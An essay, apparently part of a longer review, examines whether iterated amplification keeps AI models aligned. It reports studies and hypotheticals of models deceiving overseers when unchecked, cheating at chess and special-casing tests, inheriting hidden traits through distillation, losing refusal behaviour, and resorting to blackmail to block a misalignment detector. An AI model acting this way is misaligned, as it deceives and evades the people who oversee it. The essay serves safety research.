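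Difficult questions can also disappear from the training data because the model seldom answers them well enough to pass a filter. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) tracked models that work with images and text through five rounds of self-improvement. Easy questions made up a growing share of the data, and performance levelled off or declined. The hardest questions received the longest responses in the first round but the shortest by the fifth, when those responses averaged 136 tokens.

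*Better, Faster* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall when a small model trained on medical questions for five rounds with STaR, the method of Zelikman and colleagues. STaR checks the model's answers against known ones, but this external check did not prevent the decline. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to easy examples. With their own method, which collects more difficult examples, the model improved in every round, though by less each time.

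When a model also writes its own questions, the questions can get worse. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), performance peaked no later than round six of eight. Over the run, the share of training questions with correct answers, as judged by another model, fell from 68.5 to 43.6 per cent, even though the system filtered the questions by agreement. The researchers attribute the drop in performance to this decline in the data.

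A rising score can hide such a loss. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' first attempts became more accurate, but their answers became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar problems.

### Why open-ended tasks remain uncertain

Most of this evidence comes from sums, puzzles and exam questions with one correct answer. A program can count how many copies gave 16:25 as a train's arrival time, but ten good transit plans would all differ, so somebody has to decide which ones agree. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing. But the judge might share the workers' errors, and two plans with the same flaw could look like independent support for each other.

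Developers also need to choose questions that are only slightly harder each round. In arithmetic, they can add one digit per round. For ordinary language tasks, defining difficulty remains an open problem, according to the self-improving transformers paper, and steps too large for the model produce bad training data. In iterated amplification, the director is supposed to make hard questions manageable by dividing them into familiar ones, but none of the self-training experiments in this section used a director.

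True answers also helped in ways that open-ended tasks would not allow. They supplied the first training examples for the self-improving transformers, and Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of them to stop training before the collapse. Even for questions with known answers, the conditions under which training without labels works are unsettled, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). Some apparent gains may come from test questions already in a model's training data, or from rewards that have little to do with correctness.

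Experimenters could still measure e, A(e) and d for an orchestrated language model on questions with a held-back answer key. They could also plant a known mistake in the first round's training data and see whether later groups correct it or pass it on. But these rates may not carry over to questions nobody can answer. If every copy made the same mistake on such a question, the experimenters would see only that the copies agreed.

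## The argument that distillation preserves alignment

Copies of a model that all wanted the wrong thing would also agree with one another. No answer key lists a model's motives, so the hope that alignment survives distillation depends heavily on an argument. In 2017, Christiano put it as an induction over rounds:

X(t) is aligned ⇒ Amplify(X(t)) is aligned ⇒ X(t+1) is aligned

If the first model is aligned and both steps always hold, every later model is aligned too. Christiano noted that nobody had formalised this claim, and that a complete formal version might not be possible. In full, the argument needs four premises:

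1. A group of aligned copies, coordinated by an aligned overseer, is aligned.
2. The group is more capable than the student it trains, so it can oversee the training.
3. A student trained to match the group's answers acquires the group's aims as well as its outputs.
4. Whatever goes wrong in one round is small enough for the next round to correct.

### From aligned copies to an aligned group

People with good intentions can form an organisation that does something none of them wanted. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, does this by counting each view three times.

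Christiano thinks misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat the process. He doesn't claim that combining good agents always produces a good system.

Yudkowsky doubted that a group could become very capable on those terms. In his 2018 critique, he imagined copies that each work for one day. They start knowing only arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks, although no copy understands its mathematics. If they succeed, he argued, they are probably carrying out steps of a larger program that none of them understands. Their good intentions could not steer that program, because none of them could tell whether it was using the method for good or ill.

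Christiano accepted that aligned agents can carry out misaligned optimisation without knowing it, and that amplification works only if it adds capability without introducing such optimisation. He thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. An orchestrator with one layer of workers avoids the worst of the problem because a single instance can read the question and every reply. The objection gets stronger with each layer of delegation, and HCH has no limit on layers.

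### A teacher ahead of its student

The group should remain more capable than its student, because distillation loses some of what amplification adds. According to Zhu, the group could therefore examine how the student reached an answer and recognise a harmful plan that a single copy would miss.

Hubinger points out that the student might become stronger than its teacher. If the group checks the student every time the training target changes, the group is always at least as strong as any target the student has imitated. But the student could surpass those targets by finding a more compact way to do the group's work, and the method needs such compression to be practical. Even an overseer stronger than the student could fail if deception is easier to hide than to detect.

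A more immediate problem is that some real groups, including DynaFlow's before training, did worse than a single copy, so they had no general advantage as overseers. Even a group that answers better than a single copy may be no better at spotting deceit, which is a different skill.

Christiano's answer is to give the overseer more information as well as more ability. For example, a model that shares weights with the student could help explain the student's thinking. He also warns that a model that helps oversee itself could learn to manipulate its ratings, which would then reward further manipulation. To prevent this, the human could sometimes judge without the model's help, or the developers could sometimes substitute an older version.

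### Matching answers and matching aims

Yudkowsky was most interested in the proposal's use of imitation. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, while a system trained to win that person's approval might learn to deceive them.

His main challenge concerned imperfect imitation. An imitator that behaved just like Christiano, only slightly less intelligently, would probably be safe, but one that people merely couldn't tell apart from a human could have any harmful property that people can't detect. He compared this to testing a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Running it shows whether it solves them, but not whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

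Yudkowsky added that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a Go program that beats a historical master would be easier to build than one whose games a scholar couldn't distinguish from the master's. A learner capable of such imitation would be powerful and possibly dangerous, so the scheme might need an aligned AI in order to produce an aligned AI.

A student may also match the group's answers for its own reasons. Christiano imagines aliens breeding humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans might cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and might behave very differently as soon as they saw a chance to escape. If the aliens only test behaviour, they could mistakenly conclude that humans faithfully solve whatever problem they get.

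A commenter on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post wrote that an arbitrary supervised learning step is not safe, and that making the distillation step safe seemed the hardest part of the approach. The commenter also expected that any training restricted enough for people to trust would produce less capable systems than unrestricted training.

Christiano conceded much of this. He didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and didn't plan to depend on it. Imperfect students would make many mistakes, but he hoped to train them so that being less competent would not make them misaligned. According to Zhu, imitation mainly gets the new model started. Most of the assurance comes from further training, in which the group rates the student's work and questions it about its reasoning.

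Zhu calls it a common misconception that the plan is only to run a model for longer, imitate the result and repeat. A developer who trains a model on an orchestrator's answers and does nothing else would therefore be using the part of the method that Christiano doesn't trust to preserve alignment by itself.

### Damage that later rounds can repair

Zhu expects that in a chain of assistants delegating to one another, the hundredth would have a badly distorted idea of what the operator wants. The cycle therefore has to preserve something simpler than a full set of values. The proposal is to preserve corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI leaves people in control and helps them correct it. Nguyen explains that an AI doesn't need to understand people very well to guess that they would object to being killed, lied to or ignored.

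Christiano also expects corrigibility to strengthen itself. An agent that tries to avoid being unhelpful will look for ways it could go wrong, and what it learns will make it more careful. He describes this as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a student whose corrigibility is slightly flawed at first should become more corrigible in later rounds.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this picture, arguing that there is no basin around corrigibility itself, in the original sense of the word. A corrigible system lets engineers keep improving its other properties, but a flaw in its corrigibility could prevent them from doing so. One commenter elsewhere compared this to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Engineers can recover from installing an awkward programming language, but if they upload instructions that don't work, the probe ignores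 every later signal.

Yudkowsky has a more fundamental doubt, because he thinks that deference is unnatural for a mind and that growing intelligence tends to undo it. He compares building a deferential mind to building a superintelligence that keeps believing 51 is prime while the rest of its reasoning improves. Such a mind may be possible, but training on examples of what it ought to say would be unlikely to produce it.

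The defence rests mostly on intuition. According to Zhu, Christiano agrees that corrigibility may not be safely learnable or robust, in which case he would be far more pessimistic about his whole programme.

### One question in ten thousand

Suppose a group trains a student to estimate the costs of transit projects. The student agrees with the group on all 50,000 training questions but disagrees on one in ten thousand of the questions it gets in deployment.

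If the training questions were a fair sample of the later ones, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be

0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.007

The perfect record therefore suggests that the training set lacked the kind of question on which the student differs. With only 5,000 training questions, the chance of a perfect record would be 61 per cent, so it would be very weak evidence of such a gap.

The consequences depend on why the student differs. It may have made a random error, it may falsely believe that a rare type of track needs no maintenance, or it may prefer tunnels and understate their cost whenever it can tell that nobody will check the estimate against the bills.

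| Reason for the difference | Did the student acquire the group's aims? | Next group, made of copies of the student | Previous group, checking random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Yes | Usually corrects it | Finds it only if it happens during a check |
| False belief about track | Yes | Repeats it | Finds it about once in 10,000 checks |
| Preference for tunnels | No | Repeats it | Finds nothing if the student recognises the checks |

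If the student has the false belief, premise 3 holds because the student still tries to estimate accurately, but premise 4 fails if the next group relies on the student's copies for the facts about track. If the student has the preference for tunnels, premise 3 fails, but premise 4 could still hold if somebody found the preference and trained it away.

Comparing the new student with its teacher in the next round won't reveal the preference, because the teacher now consists of copies that share it. The two agree perfectly even where both are wrong. Keeping the previous group as an auditor helps, but it takes about 30,000 random checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a question that both get wrong. This assumes that the checks are a fair sample of real work.

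Even if the auditor finds an understated cost, they can't tell from the number alone whether it came from a false belief or a preference. A false belief about one type of track affects only estimates for that type, while a preference affects answers wherever nobody can check. As later rounds move on to questions that people can't check, the share of answers the preference affects could rise from one in ten thousand to one in ten.

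### Checking the student

In 2017, Christiano thought there was a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50 per cent, that his basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents. He said the largest technical uncertainty was how to prevent malign behaviour. He and others have proposed several safeguards, which can be combined.

The most direct safeguard is oversight during training. In Hubinger's version, the group inspects the student for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. Inspections must be early and frequent, because a model that has become deceptive may hide it. Hubinger suggests looking instead for a property that rules out deception and is easier to verify, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, rather than by the answer's consequences. The student that preferred tunnels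 would fail a test for myopia, if someone could carry one out.

Zhu describes oversight as a tax audit. Thorough checks are expensive, so the group makes them rarely and at random, but punishes any deceit severely. The student also has to explain its answers in detail, on the theory that false explanations, like false accounts, eventually fail to add up. If q is the share of answers checked, c the chance that a check catches deceit, g the gain from undetected deceit and P the penalty, deceit doesn't pay when

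qcP > (1 − qc)g

If the group checks one answer in a hundred and always recognises deceit when it checks, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain to deter deceit. If it recognises only one in ten of the deceitful answers it checks, the penalty must be more than 999 times the gain. If it can't recognise deceit at all, no penalty is large enough. The comparison also assumes that the student weighs penalties in advance, as a taxpayer would, but in training a penalty changes the model only after a check has caught something.

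In adversarial training, a second system searches for questions on which the student behaves badly, and the developers train the student on what it finds. Some failures will be too hard to find. Christiano imagined a case in which the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds of searching. The 20th would then take 12 days and the 30th 34 years, but the student might still encounter the situation that triggers the failure by chance.

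*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried the approach on a modest task, keeping descriptions of injuries out of generated stories. The researchers built a tool that helped people find descriptions of injuries that a filter would miss, and used the results to improve the filter. Readers can recognise an injury in a story, but they may not be able to tell a biased cost estimate from an unbiased one.

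Iterated amplification would use the group for the search. Christiano argues that the group needn't be perfect, because developers can repeat the search and find a fault that it missed the first time. One commenter objected that the group might search well in general but consistently miss faults in this particular student, in which case repeating the search wouldn't help. Christiano replied that searching the current student would make up about half of the group's training tasks, so a group that failed at it would not be performing well on average. That would hold if training could detect the failure, but the group would report no faults whether it had missed one or the student had none.

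In a variant called relaxed adversarial training, the student trains to imitate the group while also lowering the group's estimate of how likely the student is to cause a catastrophe. This doesn't require an actual example of the failure. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* warns that building acceptability into the training objective gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds when the model gets different kinds of questions from those in training. A model that plans internally may also end up with a different objective from the one that training rewards.

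Inspecting a model's internals is meant to reveal the reasons behind its answers. Christiano is more hopeful about finding malign failures this way than about finding ordinary mistakes. A model has to use its intelligence to do deliberate harm, and training develops intelligence only in the parts of the model that are active during training. So inspectors could look for signs of a harmful aim while the model answers ordinary training questions. In the transit example, they might find that the student always works out whether anyone will check its estimate, even when it then answers honestly.

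This requires tools that can interpret such calculations, which Zhu lists among the programme's main open problems. The tools can also become less useful if developers repeatedly train away every bad sign they can understand, because they may be left with the ones they can't. Christiano suggests that developers who aren't confident in their methods should treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

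### Good behaviour in training as evidence

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that a trained model can fail on unfamiliar questions, but disagreed about how much its behaviour on the training questions shows about its behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

Christiano expects training to keep up with the questions that arise. If the system starts to produce unusual inputs, those become the new training data. A few ordinary errors are acceptable, but a failure that disables the means of correction is not. He hopes to prevent such a failure by having the student stay well away from anything irreversible. That should be much easier to learn than matching the group exactly, since a student can get many details wrong and still keep a wide margin from catastrophe.

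Yudkowsky expects training to leave a model with odd exceptions, inputs that look typical of the training data but produce behaviour nobody intended. He doesn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them all. A system that optimises more creates more unusual situations, so it is more likely to run into such an exception. Another critic added that an AI helping with something as large as preventing a nuclear war may not have a wide margin, because avoiding catastrophe is then part of every decision.

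KataGo's record gives some support to Yudkowsky, because training against one version of the ring left it vulnerable to the next. But KataGo's task was to judge positions correctly, which is harder than staying well away from disaster. Its failures therefore show that good play in training guarantees little about correct play elsewhere, but they don't show whether a simpler property, such as not resisting correction, would carry over more reliably.

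## Experiments on what a student inherits

Small experiments can test whether a student picks up more from its teacher than the answers it trains on. Researchers typically give the teacher a trait that the student lacks, train the student on the teacher's outputs, and look for the trait in the student. The results are relevant to the third premise, that a student trained to match the group's answers also acquires the group's aims. Most of these experiments use a single model as the teacher and run only one round.

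### A love of cats in strings of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The teacher is a model with a standing instruction that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. It is given a short list of three-digit numbers to continue, and a program discards any continuation containing more than numbers and separators. The student is the same model without the instruction, and it trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

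A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher got its trait from a little extra training, so that its weights are θ + δ while the student's are still θ. On any input, the outputs of the two models differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the direction of the teacher is

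δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is positive whenever the outputs differ, so imitation moves the student's weights towards the teacher's even if the input is a list of numbers. This holds only if the two models start from the same weights and δ is small. It also applies to the weights as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire any particular trait.

When the trait comes from an instruction, the teacher and student start with identical weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector during training. When they removed the vector from the teacher but left the instruction in place, almost none of the trait passed to the student. But adding the vectors for raccoons,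 rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the model prefer those animals, and students did not learn those preferences either.

### How much the shared base model matters

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common. They used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did.

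| What the two models share | Successful runs | Median effect in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but without one the effect is rarer and much weaker.

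Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained most of their students with LoRA, a lightweight method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. DynaFlow's developers used a similar method. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also found it only with lightweight methods, but Tang and colleagues observed it in a small model after training all the weights. A test of iterated amplification that uses a lightweight method might therefore show more hidden transfer than a laboratory would get from full training.

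The effect also depends on the instructions given during the test. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student trained under the usual instruction for Qwen models, which gives the model's name and maker. Tested with the same instruction, it named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers, against a baseline of 8.9 per cent. With no instruction, it named them in only 12.9 per cent. Experimenters who check each new student for traits should therefore test it under several instructions, including those it will receive as a worker.

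### Where a difference could come from in iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, the student and the workers always share a base model, so hidden traits are most likely to pass from the workers to the student. But a copy with the same weights and instructions as the student has no hidden difference to pass on, so δ in the calculation above is zero.

Orchestration can create a difference because it gives the workers instructions. Suppose the orchestrator in the transit example tells one worker to make the strongest possible case for tunnels. The final report might recommend trams and never mention tunnels, but it could still carry traces of that instruction if the worker wrote part of it. A student trained on many such reports might come to favour tunnels. This is speculative, since the experiments above used one teacher with one instruction. If workers have opposing instructions,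 the effects might cancel out.

A student may also inherit traits from earlier rounds. If developers start each round with a fresh copy of the original model, a trait that appeared in the third round could reach the fourth student through answers that show no sign of it. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* used fresh copies, and traits seldom grew. If developers instead keep training the same model, the student starts with the trait and keeps it unless training happens to remove it.

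Using a student with a different base model would weaken the channel, but it would violate the condition that the student be the same model as the worker.

### From favourite animals to cheating at chess

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students also inherit traits more complicated than a harmless fondness for cats. In one experiment, a model played chess against an engine it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. The researchers steered a teacher towards cheating, had it write number sequences, and trained a student on them. In other experiments, the teacher had learned to count letters in a list of words, or to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. Scores on the network task are the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the model's predictions accounted for.

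| Trait | Student trained on | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating at chess | Number sequences and the teacher's probabilities | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Predicting the network | Unrelated text and the teacher's probabilities | Almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Predicting the network | Unrelated text alone | Almost no valid answers | 0.00 | 0.92 |

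The chess student inherited a tendency to cheat from data that no reader could have recognised as bad. Students trained on numbers from an unsteered teacher, or from one steered in a random direction, cheated in at most 7.3 per cent of games, so the training format did not cause the chess student's cheating. The letter-counting student inherited something useful, which shows that the same kind of training can also pass on improvements.

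In the last row, the ability did not transfer. The student learned to reply with four numbers, as the task required, but its predictions were no better than always giving the average. The teacher had the skill but never used it in the training text, and training on that text alone did not transmit it. Transfer required the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens at each position, which contain far more information than the chosen token. The chess experiment also used these probabilities. In the 2018 design, X saw only final answers, so an amplified system built that way would probably pass on less. But letter counting did transfer through ordinary text, so leaving out the probabilities is not a reliable safeguard.

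In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on number sequences, the student answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and on none with male names. An experimenter who tested this student only on prompts without names would have missed the behaviour, as with the student that preferred tunnels only when nobody could check.

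*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents. The researchers gave a teacher an unsafe habit, recorded it doing safe tasks that didn't call for the habit, and removed suspicious keywords from the records. A student trained on these records still acquired the teacher's preference for the unsafe action. Developers usually make agents cheaper to run, and check the training data, in much the same way.

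### A preference or only an association

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most subliminal learning studies use teachers that like a particular animal, such as owls. If the student then keeps mentioning owls, these studies can't show whether it has learned the preference or has only become more likely to think of owls.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence for the second explanation. When they told the teacher to hate an animal instead of loving it, the subtle bias in its outputs stayed much the same in many cases. Most of the bias seemed to come from the animal's name simply being in the instruction. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up neighbouring traits. For example, a teacher with a favourite colour can make its student more likely to name related colours.

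This distinction matters a great deal for premise 3. A worker told never to deceive the user has instructions that mention deception, and the student might inherit the topic but not the attitude toward it. The chess result is less open to this doubt because the researchers measured cheating itself.

### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

Christiano relies on the group's ratings for most of the assurance. Ratings might seem a safer channel than text, since the student trains only on what it wrote itself. Kim and Choi tested this with two students of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each student wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a copy of the student that favored one animal scored eight attempts at each prompt. Reinforcement learning then made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

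In 17 of the 46 valid settings, the student's preferences moved measurably towards the judge's animal, compared with a second student whose judge preferred a different animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the effect disappeared. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

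*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that broader misalignment can also pass to a student when the teacher only scores the tokens the student writes. An overseer made of copies of the student is therefore the least able to keep its own tendencies out of the training. An overseer from another model family would pass on less but would also be an outside influence on the goal.

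### Cheating learned from honest solutions

Filtering for good behaviour can fail more visibly. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained a model only on honest solutions and made it cheat more. They used GPT-4o mini and programming problems, each with one incorrect test case. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass this test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which counted as a hack.

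The experiment had three steps:

1. The model solved the problems under an instruction to pass the tests at any cost, even by special-casing. It cheated 28 per cent of the time.
2. The researchers drew ten attempts per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks.
3. They trained the model on these solutions without the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

The final dataset had 146 examples. A language model did most of the filtering, and the researchers then checked many examples by hand and removed two or three hacks it had missed. After training, the model cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, training on the same honest solutions made the model cheat less.

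Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on hacks alone. One reader objected that this comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction, so the model could learn to cheat when told to and would be less likely to cheat otherwise.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning that came with each solution. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32 per cent, and noted that one of the tests was wrong in 20 per cent. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered working around the faulty test and then wrote the correct program. The filter accepted the program, and the student also learned the deliberation that came with it.

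To check whether a hidden signal played a part, the researchers trained other models on the same examples. The data increased cheating in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated a great deal before this training. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on a shared base model, although it was strongest in GPT-4o mini, where subliminal learning could have added to it.

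Iterated amplification removes instructions in the same way, because the training examples leave out what the orchestrator told its workers. If an orchestrator pressed its workers to succeed by any means, the student could learn to work that way by default. Training on final answers alone would probably help, because it leaves out the suspicious reasoning. Several readers proposed testing this by training on the programs without the reasoning, and one guessed that most of the increase would disappear. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that the test would be valuable but had not run it.

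The same mechanism might make a model better behaved. Developers already use it to train the benefits of a good prompt into a model, so a student trained on the outputs of a group told to be scrupulous might be scrupulous without being told. A reader familiar with the technique had never seen anyone try it on moral traits. The experiment would be useful and inexpensive, because the hope that alignment survives distillation depends on something similar.

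### Safety scores during self-training

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the trait or the pressure to cheat. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm that nobody had planted. They compared models before and after self-training on standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests or avoids unsafe actions. Safety scores fell in every self-trained model they tested. An agent that operated a computer lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

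The researchers also measured safety during training with one method, Absolute Zero, in which a single model invents programming problems and then solves them. They ran it for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion parameters and measured safety every ten steps. Safety trended downward in both models, which suggests that the loss built up gradually. Of the study's experiments, this one is the closest to the repeated measurement that a full test requires.

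There are several reasons not to read this as a result about iterated amplification. Absolute Zero has no group of workers, and it checks answers externally by running code. The training rewarded only success at programming, so it did not reinforce refusals of harmful requests.

The Absolute Zero runs also began with base models and coding models, which may have had little safety training to lose. A base model may also avoid giving harmful help because it follows instructions poorly, so a better model would look less safe. This can't explain all the results, because the score of another system, AgentGen, also fell, and it began with a version of Llama already trained as an assistant.

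Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its experience. They then gave it those notes along with requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, the study's most striking figure, and the share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. Training did not cause the fall in refusals, since only the notes had changed, as in Skill-MAS.

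A student could still inherit the loss of safety if developers trained it on the work of an agent with such notes and then left the notes out. This would repeat the design of Azarbal and colleagues. Anyone measuring alignment in each round should test the group as well as the student, because the group may have become less safe before any distillation.

### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

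*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes evidence that a model that learns to special-case a test often becomes less trustworthy in other ways, and that learning such shortcuts can lead to deception and attempts to get around oversight.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with false tests. The model could earn the reward by writing the expected outputs into the program or by ending the program before any test ran. In runs where the model learned these tricks, it eventually used them almost every time.

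The researchers then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for a crime. Misaligned behaviour rose as cheating became more common, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. This is a reason to worry about even the small share of cheating that MiMo-V2.6's audits confirmed. In a repeated cycle, a habit learned on programming tasks could affect how the model behaves as a worker on all other tasks.

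Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes reward hacking as acceptable in that setting, can sometimes prevent the spread. A model trained this way still learned to cheat but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to. This result suggests that what a model learns from an act depends partly on what the act seems to mean. However, Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit with other models.

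### Repairing the student between rounds

Premise 4 allows some damage in each round, as long as the next round can correct it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, show that further training can repair many known faults. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method had about half an hour on one processor. The agents could not use a stronger model to generate training data.

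For each of three to five tests b, the score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method had covered:

c(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these values. For example, if a method raised one score from 0.6 to 0.8, c would be 0.5 on that test. If c on a second test were 0.08, the geometric mean would be √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.2, below the ordinary average of 0.29. A method that left any test unimproved scored zero, so the agents could not succeed by fixing a single symptom.

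For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the problem in nearly all of the open-ended conversations designed to provoke it. Improvements from optimising for a single test did not generalise. The method also rejected any training that significantly damaged general ability.

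This is good evidence that a fault need not become permanent if somebody knows what to look for. Nobody would think to look for a preference for tunnels, and they might not look for a trait that passed through numbers either. Wang, Tian and colleagues also cite evidence that some misaligned strategies survive later safety training. The repairs relied on outside tests of good behaviour, so a developer who made such repairs between rounds would no longer be testing whether the cycle preserves alignment by itself. A full test could include the repairs in a separate arm and omit them from the main one.

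None of the experiments described here trained a student on a group's answers for several rounds while measuring its alignment in each. Feng and colleagues came closest to this kind of training, but the scores they reported as safety were for truthfulness. The Absolute Zero runs included the repeated measurements but did not train on a group's answers.

Experimenters would also need to test more than what the student says about itself. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent the spread of misalignment in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this view when answering direct questions, debating and judging its own work. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared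 with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. A student could similarly pass every test of its attitudes at the end of one round and still respond badly to the training in the next.
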